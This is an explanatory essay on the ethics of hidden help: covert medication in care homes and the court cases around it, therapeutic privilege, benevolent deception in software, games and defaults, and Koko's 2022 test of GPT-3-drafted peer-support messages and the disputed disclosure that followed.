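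All parties accepted that the original decision to hide her medicines had been necessary and proportionate, and neither sedative appeared to have harmed her. District Judge Bellamy made no formal findings of fact but criticised nearly everything that had happened around that decision. Nobody seemed to have thought properly about hiding promethazine, or to have reviewed whether hiding medicine was still justified. The best-interests decision appeared to have involved no relative, representative or social worker.

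The difference between the drugs matters because thyroxine replaces a hormone the body needs and mainly benefits the patient, whereas a sedative also makes a resident easier to look after. The people who had agreed to hide thyroxine had not considered whether AG's interests were the only reason for hiding diazepam. Bellamy thought the change to diazepam should have triggered a review by itself.

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Covert medication and deprivation of liberty* quotes Bellamy's guidance for later cases. Care homes must consult health professionals and the family, and the assessment and authorisation must both mention the hidden treatment. If an authorisation lasts more than six months, the plan should provide for regular reviews, possibly monthly, and any change of medicine should also prompt a review. The person's representative should be fully involved. If those involved can't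 agree, they should apply to a court at once. Bellamy refused to limit all authorisations to six months, since a longer period could be reasonable with enough reviews.

A district judge's ruling does not bind other courts. But Mental Capacity Law and Policy argues that carers who skip the steps in the Mental Capacity Act would also lose the Act's protection if someone sued them.

### What carers must do now

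The present procedure comes from several bodies. One is CQC, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects care services in England. Another is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, whose standard for care homes is NICE's *Quality statement 6*. Put together with the NHS guide, their requirements come to roughly this:

1. Try everything else. Staff should stop any medicine the person doesn't need and find out why they are refusing the rest. The tablets may just be too big.
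2. Assess the person's capacity to make this decision. If they have it, they may refuse, however unwise that seems, and hiding the medicine would be a civil wrong, trespass to the person.
3. Hold a best-interests meeting. It should include care staff, the prescriber, a pharmacist and somebody who can put the person's own views, such as a relative or an independent advocate. The person should attend too, if possible. In an emergency a quick discussion will do, with a formal meeting as soon as possible afterwards.
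4. Decide about each medicine separately. A pharmacist has to check the method, because crushing a tablet designed to release its contents over 24 hours could cause an overdose. A prescriber then has to authorise it.
5. Write down the assessment, the decision and who took part. After that, staff log every hidden dose and every failed attempt to give one.
6. Review the plan when a dose changes, when staff add a medicine, when the person regains capacity, and at regular intervals even if nothing has changed.

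The principle behind these steps is that help hidden from the recipient must be visible to other people who can stop it. Patients normally monitor their own treatment to a large extent. A woman who feels drowsy after a new tablet complains to her doctor or stops taking it. She can't do either if she doesn't know she has taken it, so somebody else has to connect the drowsiness with the drug and have the power to act. This is why CQC insists that "the decision must not be taken alone", and why each dose is worth recording.

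Publishing the rules is also a form of disclosure, because anyone can learn that care homes may hide medicine in food and can tell their family beforehand what they would want.

Homes do not always follow the procedure. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, reports that inspectors at Hilltop Hall Nursing Home could not always find capacity assessments and best-interests decisions in the records of residents who were getting hidden medicines. The inspectors rated the home inadequate, partly because of how it handled medicines.

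A change in the law may have weakened outside checks more broadly. AG's hidden medicines came before a judge because the law treated her as deprived of her liberty. The test courts then used covered anyone who lacked the capacity to choose where to live, was under continuous supervision and was not free to leave. The UK Supreme Court overruled that test in June, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). Courts must now look at the person's whole situation, and someone without legal capacity can still validly consent to living in a home by showing that they are happy there. Lyons (2026), in *Deprivation of liberty*, expects that the care of hundreds of thousands of people will no longer need authorisation.

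The rules on hidden medicine still apply to all of them. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI resources* points out that the judges relied considerably on the other safeguards in the Mental Capacity Act. But fewer outsiders will now have a reason to open a resident's care plan. Sedatives make this more worrying, because a drug that a resident doesn't know she is taking may make her seem content with the home. The Supreme Court did say that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt, but an assessor who doesn't know about the sedative would have no reason to doubt what they see.

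### Deceiving people for the sake of their autonomy

Oversight can show that carers are acting for good reasons, but not that the deception is compatible with respect for the patient. Philosophers usually object to deception because it takes away a person's control over their own life, manipulates them and betrays their trust. Abdool (2017), in *Deception in Caregiving*, argues that for patients who lack capacity these same considerations can count in favour of deceiving them, and that in some cases deception enhances their autonomy.

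This is plausible when the illness itself stops a person from running their life. Severe thyroid deficiency can slow the mind, so hidden thyroxine might have preserved some of AG's ability to decide things for herself. The same reasoning counts against the diazepam, since a sedative tends to dull whatever judgement a person with dementia still has. A carer who appeals to autonomy therefore has to say what the particular drug will let the patient do. The man who wanted to go on fishing is a better example than AG, because he was sedated briefly to allow treatment that would let him do so.

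Pugh (2014), in *Ravines and Sugar Pills*, makes a bolder claim that also covers people with full capacity. In the paper's example, Jim and Becky are running from a wild beast, and Jim, who is ahead, reaches a ravine five metres wide. Becky could jump it, but she believes four metres is her limit and would falter if she knew the true distance. Jim tells her over a walkie-talkie that it is four metres. She jumps as far as she can and gets across.

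In another version, Jim dislikes Becky. The ravine is three metres wide, but he tells her it is six, so she doesn't try. Pugh thinks only this second lie damages her autonomy, because it replaces her aims with Jim's. The first lie does take away her say over how she escapes, which Pugh calls a loss of local autonomy. But it serves a goal she cares about far more and could not have achieved without the false belief.

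Pugh applies this to placebos, treatments that the doctor believes have no direct effect on the patient's condition. In a British survey he cites, 97 percent of family doctors had at some time used a treatment with no specific value for the patient's complaint, and 12 percent had used something inert, such as a sugar pill. About 82 percent thought it wrong to use placebos deceptively, yet fewer than one in ten of those who used them told patients exactly what they were getting. Around half said something like "this therapy has helped many other patients". This is true, but Pugh argues that it is probably meant to make the patient think the pill contains a drug.

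Pugh would allow a doctor to deceive in this way on two conditions. The doctor must be acting for the patient's ends and have good reason to think the patient would rather feel better than know the truth. The placebo must also be necessary, which may mean no other treatment is available. One objection is that some patients would prefer the truth. Pugh replies that the doctor cannot avoid guessing, because honesty also assumes something about what the patient values.

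That reply is weaker than it looks, because a patient can correct an honest doctor who guesses wrong but not a deceptive one. Pugh's case also depends on placebos working best when patients don't know about them, which he admits is disputed. His main example is a patient with irritable bowel syndrome, and one of the studies he cites as evidence against this assumption is a randomised trial of openly prescribed placebos for that condition.

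Pugh also concedes that deceptive placebos may have to stay prohibited even if they are sometimes right. If patients knew that doctors could prescribe them, they might expect less from every treatment, and even real drugs work partly through expectation. A practice that works only while the public believes it is forbidden is hard to oversee. Hiding medicine in food in care homes does not have this problem, because thyroxine works just as well when the public knows the practice is allowed.

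For the same reason, the argument about the ravine applies only partly to AG. Becky gets across because of her false belief, whereas AG's false belief about her lunch only bypassed her refusal. Becky also wanted to reach the other side, but a patient who refuses a tablet may or may not want what it would do for her, depending on why she refuses. A patient who spits it out because it is bitter, or because she mistakes the nurse for a stranger, has not rejected being well, but one who has said for years that she doesn't want the treatment has come much closer to doing so.

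### Discovery, and one concealment after another

A patient who finds medicine in her dinner may stop trusting food and the people who feed her. Guidry-Grimes, Dean and Victor (2021), in *Covert administration of medication in food*, think that defenders of the practice overlook how much this matters. Eating helps people keep their sense of identity, and a person whose identity is already unstable has few other ways to do so. There is also a physical danger. Under the NHS guide, the best-interests meeting should consider whether the person might refuse food or drink because they think it contains medicine.

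Discovery would do so much damage that carers have to keep preventing it, which can create what Guidry-Grimes and colleagues call an ongoing deception loop. They accept that hiding medicine is sometimes justified but argue that the moral harms build up over time, so a decision that was right in the first month may no longer be right in the third year.

The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Re A* (2024) concerns A, a woman with a mild learning disability and autism whose ovaries did not function normally and who at 18 had not gone through puberty. She refused hormone tablets. A judge blamed her mother's influence and in 2019 had her moved to a care home. When she still refused, the judge authorised covert medication. From December 2020, staff offered her a tablet every day and, when she declined it, crushed it into her food.

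The court excluded A's mother from the hearings about the medicine in case she told her daughter. For two years the mother's lawyers took part in open hearings without knowing that there were also closed ones. In 2022 a new judge, Mr Justice Poole, told the mother about the medicine but forbade her to tell A. Early in 2023, professionals told A that she had been through puberty but not that they had brought it about. In January 2024 A's solicitor pressed her on why she wouldn't take the medicine, which by then she had been eating for three years. A answered that her mother would not force her, "because it's my body".

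A judge had approved the plan, the court reviewed it regularly, and the Official Solicitor, a public official who acts for people without capacity, represented A throughout. But as Poole later observed, nobody at the closed hearings disagreed, so there was no prospect of an appeal. Hidden help needs an overseer with some reason to object, and the court had excluded A's mother, the person most likely to do so. It had a serious reason, since she had obstructed A's medical care for years, but it could have appointed someone else to argue the other side.

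Poole had asked in 2022 for a plan to move from hidden to open treatment. Eighteen months later there was still no plan, because the professionals did not think stopping was in A's interests. Her hormone specialist said that telling her would be like deliberately stepping on a landmine. Poole thought she would probably find out anyway, since one person's mistake would be enough, and that it would be better for her to hear it in a planned way. In March 2024 he ruled that the hidden doses should stop, that A should learn what had happened, and that she should go home. He wrote that people should ask how and when covert medication will end before they start it.

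The council and the Official Solicitor appealed and lost. Martin (2024), a clinical psychologist who observed the hearing that October, reports that A had been home since July and was taking the hormone tablets by choice. Poole had thought this unlikely.

The evidence that A was taking the tablets is mostly her mother's word, though A also took them during eight days in hospital. A blood test there did not show the expected hormone level, but a doctor said this proved nothing because she had been ill. A was reunited with her mother and returned home at about the same time as she learned the truth, so it is impossible to say which changed her mind. The outcome does not show that hiding the tablets was wrong in 2020, when she risked never going through puberty, which is permanent once it has happened. It does count against the specialist's prediction, and it suggests that A had refused the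 tablets for five years partly because of who was offering them and where.

### Patients who can decide for themselves

In England, medicine may be hidden only from patients who lack the capacity to decide about it, and a best-interests meeting cannot extend this to patients who have capacity. Doctors in many countries do have a narrower permission, which lawyers and ethicists call therapeutic privilege, to withhold a diagnosis, a prognosis or the risks of a treatment from capable patients to spare them serious harm. Kropf (2026), in *Unjust silence*, notes that many legal systems now limit this privilege to narrow exceptions where the harm would be serious and imminent.

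Ethicists disagree about whether even that much is defensible. Edwin, cited by Kropf, rejects the privilege because it disregards the autonomy of a competent person. Some want doctors to weigh the reasons on each side, while others regard the privilege as legitimate mainly in emergencies and for patients who cannot consent. This last view is close to the existing rules on hidden medicine.

Patients expect to hear bad news from their doctors, so a doctor who withholds a prognosis to keep a patient hopeful is usually deceiving her. None of the arguments for hidden medicine does much to excuse this. Abdool's argument concerns people who lack capacity, but a capable patient needs the information to use her capacity. Pugh's requires that the false belief help the patient achieve her own ends, and not knowing a prognosis more often hinders her. He borrows an example from the philosopher Suzy Killmister,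 in which someone who wants cake goes to the wrong cupboard and takes a roll of dog food. A woman with three months to live who puts off visiting her sister until next summer would also fail to get what she wants because of a false belief, and her doctor knows the belief is false.

A doctor also has to predict which patients the truth would harm. Kropf points out that being told they have a few months to live might overwhelm one patient, relieve another, and prompt a third to make arrangements. A doctor who doesn't know a patient well enough to judge this may fall back on assumptions about age. The doctor may then tell older patients less, assuming that they can't take it in or that their remaining years matter less. Kropf calls this testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving someone's word too little weight out of prejudice. Kropf explains how this could happen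 but gives no figures for how often it does. Time pressure makes it more believable, since saying less also gets a doctor to the next patient sooner.

Therapeutic privilege, as Kropf describes it, relies largely on one professional's judgement, which the care-home rules forbid. Kropf suggests involving relatives, who often know better what the patient fears and can cope with, though they too can ignore what the patient says. But if a doctor asks a capable woman's family whether to tell her she is dying, they learn it before she does. Third parties watch over AG's medicines because she is unable to do it herself. A capable patient can oversee her own care, and her doctor can ask her before the test results arrive how much she wants to know.

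## Hidden help in software, games and default options, with and without disclosure

Software designers also deceive users for the users' own benefit. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) criticized researchers for concentrating on eliminating malicious deception and neglecting the useful kind. Eytan Adar, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, has collected hundreds of examples. Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan worked at Microsoft Research.

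They define benevolent deception as deception that aims to benefit the user as well as the developer. The opposite is malevolent deception, which benefits a system's owner at the user's expense. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*, a magazine article about Adar's collection, gives the example of advertisements that trick people into clicking when they are trying to close them.

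The framework comes from criminology, where investigators look for motive, means and opportunity. The motive is often a gap between what a system does and what its user expects or needs. The means is whatever the designer shows or leaves out to cover that gap, and the opportunity is some limit on what the user can notice. A care home in Düsseldorf had all three when it put up a fake bus stop outside. Some residents with dementia had been wandering off to try to get home, and they still recognised a bench and an official-looking sign. They now sit and wait for a bus there until someone gently invites them back in.

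### Who gained

Adar's interest began with a story about telephones. In the 1960s, the first electronic exchanges occasionally misdialled. Engineers let the exchange connect the caller to the wrong number rather than cut the call off or play an error message. Most callers assumed they had made the mistake themselves, hung up and tried again, and went on thinking the telephone system never failed.

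This is a poor example of benevolence. The deception gave callers almost no benefit, because they could have redialled just as quickly after hearing an error message. It protected the telephone company's reputation by letting customers take the blame, and it made a stranger get up and answer the phone.

Netflix had a better reason for hiding a failure. In 2010 its engineers explained that they had built each part of the service to keep working when other parts broke down. If the recommendation system fails, subscribers see popular titles instead of personalised ones, so they can still find something to watch and don't see an error. Whether this deceives anybody depends on the list's heading. "Popular" would be true, but "Chosen for you" would be false, and a subscriber who trusted it might waste an evening on a film that didn't suit them.

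Hidden help can benefit some users and harm others. Some amusement parks put up signs that overstate the waiting time for a ride. Visitors who expect to wait forty minutes and wait thirty are pleased, and the park has a calmer queue. But a family that gives up on the ride because of the sign has missed it because of a false number, and will probably never know.

Robots for physical rehabilitation offer the clearest benefit to users. People recovering from an injury may stop short of what they can do because they think of the limb as weak. Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me* gives Adar's simplest example of how a robot could help by understating the patient's movement. A patient moved his arm 10 degrees yesterday. Today he reaches 10 degrees again, but the robot's display shows 9. He knows he can manage 10, so he tries a little harder and gets to 11.

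Engineers who want to covertly distort the feedback a rehabilitation patient sees first have to find out how large a distortion will go unnoticed. In *Perceptual Limits for a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment Using Visual Feedback Distortion*, Brewer, Fagan and colleagues (2005) measured the just noticeable difference, roughly the smallest change a person can reliably detect. For one person with a motor impairment, it was 46 percent for force and 45 percent for distance. Someone pressing with 2 newtons could therefore increase to about 2.9 without being sure that anything had changed. If the display understates the force by less than this margin, the patient has to press harder to reach the same mark on the screen, with no clear sign of doing so.

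An earlier study, *Effects of Visual Feedback Distortion for the Elderly and the Motor-Impaired* (Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka, 2004), used distortions based on such measurements. Elderly participants increased their force by 72.5 percent, and one person with a motor impairment nearly doubled theirs. Participants seem to have judged their effort from the screen rather than from their muscles. In the 2005 study, what the display showed accounted for 99 percent of the variation in how hard people said they were working, even when the display was wrong.

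The patient is the main beneficiary of this deception, provided that pressing harder improves recovery, which these short experiments did not test. The case resembles Pugh's ravine, since the false belief helps the patient do something he wants to do. Unlike jumping a ravine of known width, though, using the robot carries the risk that the patient won't know when to stop, because people judge that by their sense of effort. A patient who has lost that sense needs a therapist who can see the true readings.

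Adar gives the user's permission a lot of weight. The writer Casey Johnston, who is always late, wanted a version of Google Maps that would tell her to leave home earlier than it calculated she needed to. Adar thought this would probably be acceptable if the user had decided to become punctual, and questionable if the company had decided it for her. The difficulty, he pointed out, is that someone who has asked for a lie knows about it. Still, many people set a clock ten minutes fast, and it helps them for a while. Johnston would be easier to fool than they are, because she wouldn't know how many minutes the map had added on a given day.

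### Hidden assistance in games

Many games help the weaker player. When two people play each other, this help also affects the opponent, who may be misled without benefiting.

*Effects of balancing for physical abilities on player performance, experience and self-esteem* (Gerling and colleagues, 2014) compared three ways of evening out a two-player dance game when players differ in physical ability rather than practice. Explicit balancing, which is common in commercial games, lowered players' self-esteem and made them feel less connected to each other. Hidden balancing raised self-esteem and narrowed the gap in scores without changing who won. A second study applied these results to pairs in which one player had a mobility disability and used a wheelchair.

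The dance game suggests that disclosing help has a substantial downside, but it does not isolate the effect of knowing about the help. The explicit and hidden versions balanced the game in different ways, so players may have disliked what the explicit version did and not just being able to see it. A cleaner experiment would use the same adjustment in both conditions and disclose it in only one.

Aim assistance suits such an experiment because it is easy to hide. Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues (2011), in *Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play*, proposed it because traditional handicaps can be too obvious and change the nature of a game. An area cursor enlarges the active region around the pointer so that a near miss counts as a hit. Target gravity pulls the pointer towards a nearby target, and a sticky target slows the pointer as it passes over. The player still aims and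 fires, and an onlooker would struggle to tell a helped shot from a skilled one.

Depping and colleagues (2016) studied the effect of disclosing such help in *How Disclosing Skill Assistance Affects Play Experience in a Multiplayer First-Person Shooter Game*. They wanted people of unequal skill to be able to enjoy a match together. For *How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?*, Sako, Ikeda and colleagues (2025) built a shooting game that steered the crosshair towards the opponent, at one of three strengths depending on the player's skill. Four players with upper-limb disabilities and five able-bodied players played one-on-one matches with and without the assistance, and with and without being told about it.

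The assistance cut the average score gap between disabled and able-bodied players from 556 points to between 282 and 344. Players with disabilities won three to five matches with it and at most one without it. Both groups found the assisted matches fairer and more enjoyable, and telling them about the assistance made no notable difference to their ratings or to the results.

An experiment with nine players could have detected only a very large effect of disclosure, so it doesn't refute the worry about self-esteem. The interviews with the players are more useful. Seven of the nine thought the assistance should be disclosed, and all four players with disabilities saw no need to hide it. Novices without disabilities wanted to know about it because that would help them accept losing. Skilled players without disabilities didn't mind whether it was disclosed, because they expected to win anyway.

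A designer who hides assistance to spare disabled players embarrassment may therefore be protecting them from something they don't feel. Cureton warns about this mistake in work on offensive help, and Sako and colleagues found a hint of it among spectators when they showed recordings of the matches to 29 people, 17 of them with disabilities. The able-bodied spectators judged the unassisted matches more harshly than the disabled spectators did, possibly because they assumed that disabled players must need help.

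The novices' answer is a reason to tell the opponent about the help even when the helped player would prefer silence. Someone who loses to a player with hidden assistance comes away with a slightly wrong idea of their own ability. That hardly matters in a casual game between friends, but it would matter more in a tournament, where the loser could reasonably say that this was not the contest they had entered.

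### Telling people about a default

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably affects what people choose, without forbidding any option or making it much more costly. The best-known kind is the default option, which takes effect unless a person picks something else. For example, employees are much more likely to save for retirement if their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out.

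The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008) that nudges "typically work best in the dark". If a school tells pupils that it has rearranged the cafeteria to improve their diet, they may look for the chips. In 2011, a House of Lords committee thought that telling people directly about a nudge would be ethically best, but it accepted nudges that a perceptive person could spot, partly because fuller disclosure might make them less effective.

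Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this on end-of-life decisions in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*. People filled in a practice advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person would want if too ill to say. They chose an overall goal and then decided, for each of five treatments (resuscitation, dialysis, a feeding tube, intensive care and a ventilator), whether to accept it to prolong life, decline it in favour of comfort, or leave the decision to someone else.

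The researchers had already ticked answers favouring comfort on a randomly chosen half of the forms and answers favouring prolonging life on the other half. Some people read beforehand that their form would have answers ticked, how to change them, and that another group's form would have the opposite answers ticked. The others learned this only after they had finished. The table gives the average answers for the five treatments on that first form.

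| Answers already ticked | Told about this | Chose comfort | Left it to someone else | Chose to prolong life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Afterwards | 46.9% | 28.8% | 24.2% |
| Comfort | Beforehand | 50.7% | 22.4% | 26.9% |
| Prolonging life | Afterwards | 30.2% | 28.2% | 41.6% |
| Prolonging life | Beforehand | 41.2% | 20.9% | 37.9% |

Without a warning, the default changed the share of people choosing comfort by 16.7 percentage points. With a warning, it changed the share by 9.5 points. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that policymakers can be open about defaults "with little diminution" in their effect, but this somewhat understates a drop of more than two-fifths. When the five treatments were considered individually, the default still had a statistically significant effect among people who were warned only for dialysis.

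The drop may not have been a loss, however, because the warning may mainly have helped people resist a default that went against their own wishes. On the question about overall goals, more than three-quarters of people in every group chose comfort, whatever their form had ticked. The warning raised the share choosing comfort by 11 percentage points among those whose form favoured prolonging life, but by only about 4 points among those whose form already favoured comfort. It also seems to have made people less inclined to leave the decision to someone else. This pattern fits the explanation, but one experiment can't establish it.

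The rest of the experiment suggests that disclosure does not fully undo the effect of an arbitrary default. After everyone knew about the defaults, they filled in the directive again on a form with nothing ticked. Among people who had just learned of the default, 47.3 percent chose comfort if their first form had favoured it, compared with 36.3 percent if it had favoured prolonging life. Loewenstein and colleagues are unsure why. People may have come to see the choice differently, wanted to be consistent, or not bothered to think it through again.

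The participants were unpaid alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*. Their mean age was about 50, and they were better educated than most Americans. The paper gives their number as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another. Their answers did not affect anyone's treatment. The warning was also unusual because it made clear that other people had received the opposite default. A hospital, by contrast, would choose its default on purpose, and patients who knew that might take it as medical advice or resent it as pressure.

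*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could contribute real money to reducing carbon emissions. A default amount raised what they gave. Some participants were also told that the default might influence them, some were told its purpose, and some were told both. None of these messages significantly changed the default's effect. The choice was more realistic than a practice directive in that participants actually gave up the money, but people probably have weaker views about a small donation than about a ventilator.

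### What the later reviews found

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (2025), a meta-analysis of 117 effects from 23 publications, found that people on average followed nudges slightly more when they knew about them. Knowing made no difference to outcomes other than behaviour. The increase appeared mostly in online studies and in those that changed the structure of a choice, as defaults do. An earlier version, *'Fear of the Light'?* (2023), noted that only two of its studies took place outside a laboratory or a website, and that defaults were over-represented.

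Disclosure can make a default more persuasive. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent by choice*, found that people complied more with online defaults when the disclosure was voluntary and came up front. *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices* similarly reports that shoppers were much more willing to accept a grocery cart already filled with climate-friendly food when they knew about the default. This helps honest shops, but a dishonest shop could also win customers' trust by disclosing a default that mostly benefits the shop.

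Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, surveyed the same literature and disputed its usual conclusion that disclosure changes nothing. One general reason for caution is that disclosure can't weaken a nudge that had no effect in the first place, and many nudges may have little. A much-cited 2022 meta-analysis, re-examined in Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), put the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people. After correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. This objection doesn't apply to the end-of-life experiment, because its hidden default plainly worked.

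It is fairly well established that disclosing a default seldom stops it from working, but the effect of disclosure on other hidden help is much less clear. A default keeps some of its effect when people know about it, because changing an answer still takes effort. The rehabilitation robot, however, works only if the patient believes the display, and nobody seems to have tested it on patients who know that the numbers may be wrong.

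### Announcing a practice, marking an instance

Bovens distinguished two things people mean when they ask for nudges to be transparent. An institution can announce that it uses a type of influence, or it can make each instance, which philosophers call a token, recognisable when it happens. He imagined a government that announces a programme of subliminal images against smoking. Television viewers would all know about the programme but could not tell when it was working on them. Bovens thought such an announcement was not enough.

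These correspond roughly to standing disclosure and disclosure in the moment. But Bovens did not require a label on every instance, only that a watchful person be able to spot the influence, work out its purpose and raise the alarm if it went too far. *Nudgeability* (2022), a review of when people are open to nudges, observes that many people do not spontaneously notice that someone is nudging them. For a default on a public form, one observant person may be enough, because everyone gets the same form and a single complaint can protect them all. One observer is not enough when the influence differs from person to person, as with aiming assistance or the advice an AI system fits to each user, because a player who spots nothing strange in their own game has no way of noticing what happens in somebody else's.

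Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the word "nudge" in their 2008 book of that name, took the publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls. It forbids a government from adopting any policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens, and they thought companies should follow it too. The principle allows a nudge to go undisclosed, as long as disclosure wouldn't embarrass whoever uses it.

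The telephone exchange fails both tests. Callers could not tell an equipment fault from their own dialling mistake, and the company would hardly have wanted to advertise that it let customers blame themselves for its errors. Netflix easily passes the publicity principle because it has publicly described its substitute recommendations. It passes Bovens's test only if it labels the page honestly, since very few subscribers read engineers' reports on server failures.

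The two tests give different results for the rehabilitation robot. A hospital could defend it in public, and could tell patients when they sign up that the display may sometimes understate their force. But it fails Bovens's test, because the engineers deliberately kept the distortion too small for a watchful patient to detect. Thaler and Sunstein come close to agreeing with Bovens here. They objected to subliminal advertising even if a government disclosed it, arguing that people cannot monitor an influence they cannot see.

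That objection is weaker when somebody else can see what is hidden from the patient. A therapist reading the true force on another screen can stop the session, much as a pharmacist can stop a hidden medicine. If the patient also agreed in advance and can switch to an accurate display, Bovens's test seems too strict, though it seems about right without the therapist.

A game could satisfy the publicity principle by announcing in the rules or on the opening screen that weaker players may get help with aiming. This would also tell opponents that they might face an assisted player, without identifying anyone. Marking the assisted player on the screen would meet Bovens's requirement as well, but it risks the loss of self-esteem that Gerling and colleagues found. Since the players with disabilities in the shooting game had no wish to hide their assistance, the designer could let each player decide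 whether to show the mark. In a competition with prizes, opponents have a strong claim to know who is assisted, so the player should probably not have that choice.

A default on an advance directive passes Bovens's test in one respect, because anyone can see a tick in a box. The purpose is harder to see. A hospital might have ticked the box for comfort care because most patients say they want it, or because intensive care is expensive, and the form would look the same. The two reasons differ under the publicity principle, since few hospitals would defend the second to a patient's family. But the hospital applies the principle to itself, and an administrator acting on the second reason can give the first in public. To tell which reason was real, an outsider would need to see the records of how the hospital chose its default. Even if the hospital gave its real reason, the default would still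 affect patients who had read and understood it, so a hospital that wants to know what patients prefer would do better to leave the boxes empty.

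## Koko's emotional support messages written with GPT-3

For a few days in October 2022, volunteers on a peer-support service called Koko could let a language model write their replies to people in distress. Koko is a nonprofit that works through messaging apps. A user describes a problem in a few sentences, and a chatbot called Koko Bot passes it anonymously to another user, who doesn't need to be a therapist and sends back some encouragement. According to New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), Koko's website said that more than two million people had used the service, most of them adolescents.

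Koko's recipients knew they were getting help, and the argument that followed was about how much of that help came from a person. Maimonides ranked charity higher when the poor did not know who had given it, but the value of sympathy, unlike that of money, may depend on who gives it.

The test ran on Discord, a chat platform. A volunteer who had received someone's post could write a reply alone or choose to write one "With Koko", which had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from the family behind ChatGPT, produce a draft. According to *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, which draws on a video by Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, the volunteer could send the draft, edit it or discard it. In the video, GPT-3 drafts a reply to someone who is finding it hard to become a better person. The draft begins "I hear you" and ends "But you're not alone."

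About 4,000 people received replies written at least partly by GPT-3. The number of replies is less certain. Morris wrote of "about 30,000 messages", which Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* took to be the number sent with AI assistance. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* says volunteers had the option of AI assistance on 30,000 posts and used it about half the time, which would put the number of AI-assisted replies nearer 15,000.

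Recipients saw the notification "Someone replied to your post! (written in collaboration with Koko Bot)". According to an NBC News report, *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), the notification gave no further details of the bot's role, and recipients could opt out only by not reading the reply. Graber-Stiehl (2023), writing in *Nature*, reports that each draft came with the words "I'm just a robot, but here's an idea of how I might respond", but that volunteers didn't know GPT-3 had generated it.

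The notification was easy to misread because Koko Bot already relayed every message and suggested openers to volunteers, such as "I've been there". A regular user could reasonably have thought that a person had picked an opener and written the rest. The Discord server's introduction encouraged this reading with its promise that Koko "connects you with real people who truly get you".

### What Morris said first, and what he said later

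Morris announced the test on Twitter on 6 January 2023, writing that Koko had "provided mental health support to about 4,000 people". He reported that recipients rated messages composed by AI and supervised by humans significantly higher than messages humans wrote alone (p < .001), and that response times halved, to well under a minute. But Koko soon withdrew the feature because, Morris wrote, "it didn't work" once people found out that a machine had helped to write the messages.

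Most readers took this to mean that Koko had comforted thousands of troubled people with messages they thought a human had written, and then told them the truth. The thread got more than eight million views and a lot of anger.

Morris then said that readers had misunderstood him. He told Vice, for *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), that recipients had known "from the start" because of the notification. He gave conflicting explanations of who the disappointed "people" were. He told Gizmodo that he had meant himself and his team, but NowThis' *When AI Meets Mental Health ... Where is the Line?* (2023) reports him as saying that he meant the volunteers. Some months later, Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* reported that the company's leaders had found that users could often spot the bot's replies and disliked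 them once they knew.

The two accounts imply different results. In the first, ratings were high until Koko disclosed the AI's role and then fell, so the test would have directly measured how much disclosure lowered them. In the second, Koko never made a separate disclosure. Recipients had the notification all along and still preferred the messages written with GPT-3, so the test showed, at most, that a vague label did little harm. In that case, "didn't work" mostly described Morris's own experience of reading the messages. He told Fast Company, for *People are using AI for therapy*, that they seemed right but added, "I don't feel supported".

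The second account is more believable on this point. Nobody has produced ratings from before and after a disclosure, and Morris told NBC that he had no official data to share. His explanation of the failure also predates the test. In the thread, he argues that a machine's sympathy sounds inauthentic because machines have no lived experience, and that its replies feel less valuable because they take no effort. Morris, Kouddous and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications*, had already made both points in similar words about an earlier Koko system. He seems to have been repeating a view he already held, although it read like a finding from the test.

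The high ratings are weak evidence too. Volunteers decided when to use GPT-3 and could discard its bad drafts, so Koko's comparison was not randomized. The ratings do have some independent support from a study by the computer scientist Tim Althoff and colleagues, described in Scientific American. Nearly half the recipients in that study preferred peer-support messages written with a chatbot's help, and rated them as 20 percent more empathetic.

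### Consent and review

Even by Morris's later account, Koko tried a new technology on people who came to it upset, many of them young. Leslie Wolf, a law professor who teaches research ethics, told NBC she was worried about how little Koko had told these users, and that careless text could make someone in mental pain feel worse. John Torous, a psychiatrist, told Gizmodo that anyone going beyond the standard of care should "overly disclose" what they are doing. The linguist Emily Bender asked who would be accountable if the AI made a harmful suggestion, and whether Koko was leaving that responsibility to the volunteers who chose to use the AI.

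Morris replied that users had not been deceived, because of the notification, and that the test added no risk. He said that every user consents on joining and that Koko collects no names, email addresses or other identifying details, so a university would have exempted the test from the usual consent requirements. Edwards reports in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Morris gave another reason, which was that he did not plan to publish the results. Morris also said that Koko sends users at higher risk to crisis lines and had monitored the replies closely while the feature was live.

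Morris had a strong legal position. The American rules that require an institutional review board, a committee that protects research subjects, apply mainly to research with federal support, and he said that Koko had none. Gizmodo and Edwards both had to correct early stories in which they had reported otherwise. It was also reasonable to try the feature, because Koko is free, therapists are scarce, and a frightened teenager benefits from getting a kind answer in under a minute.

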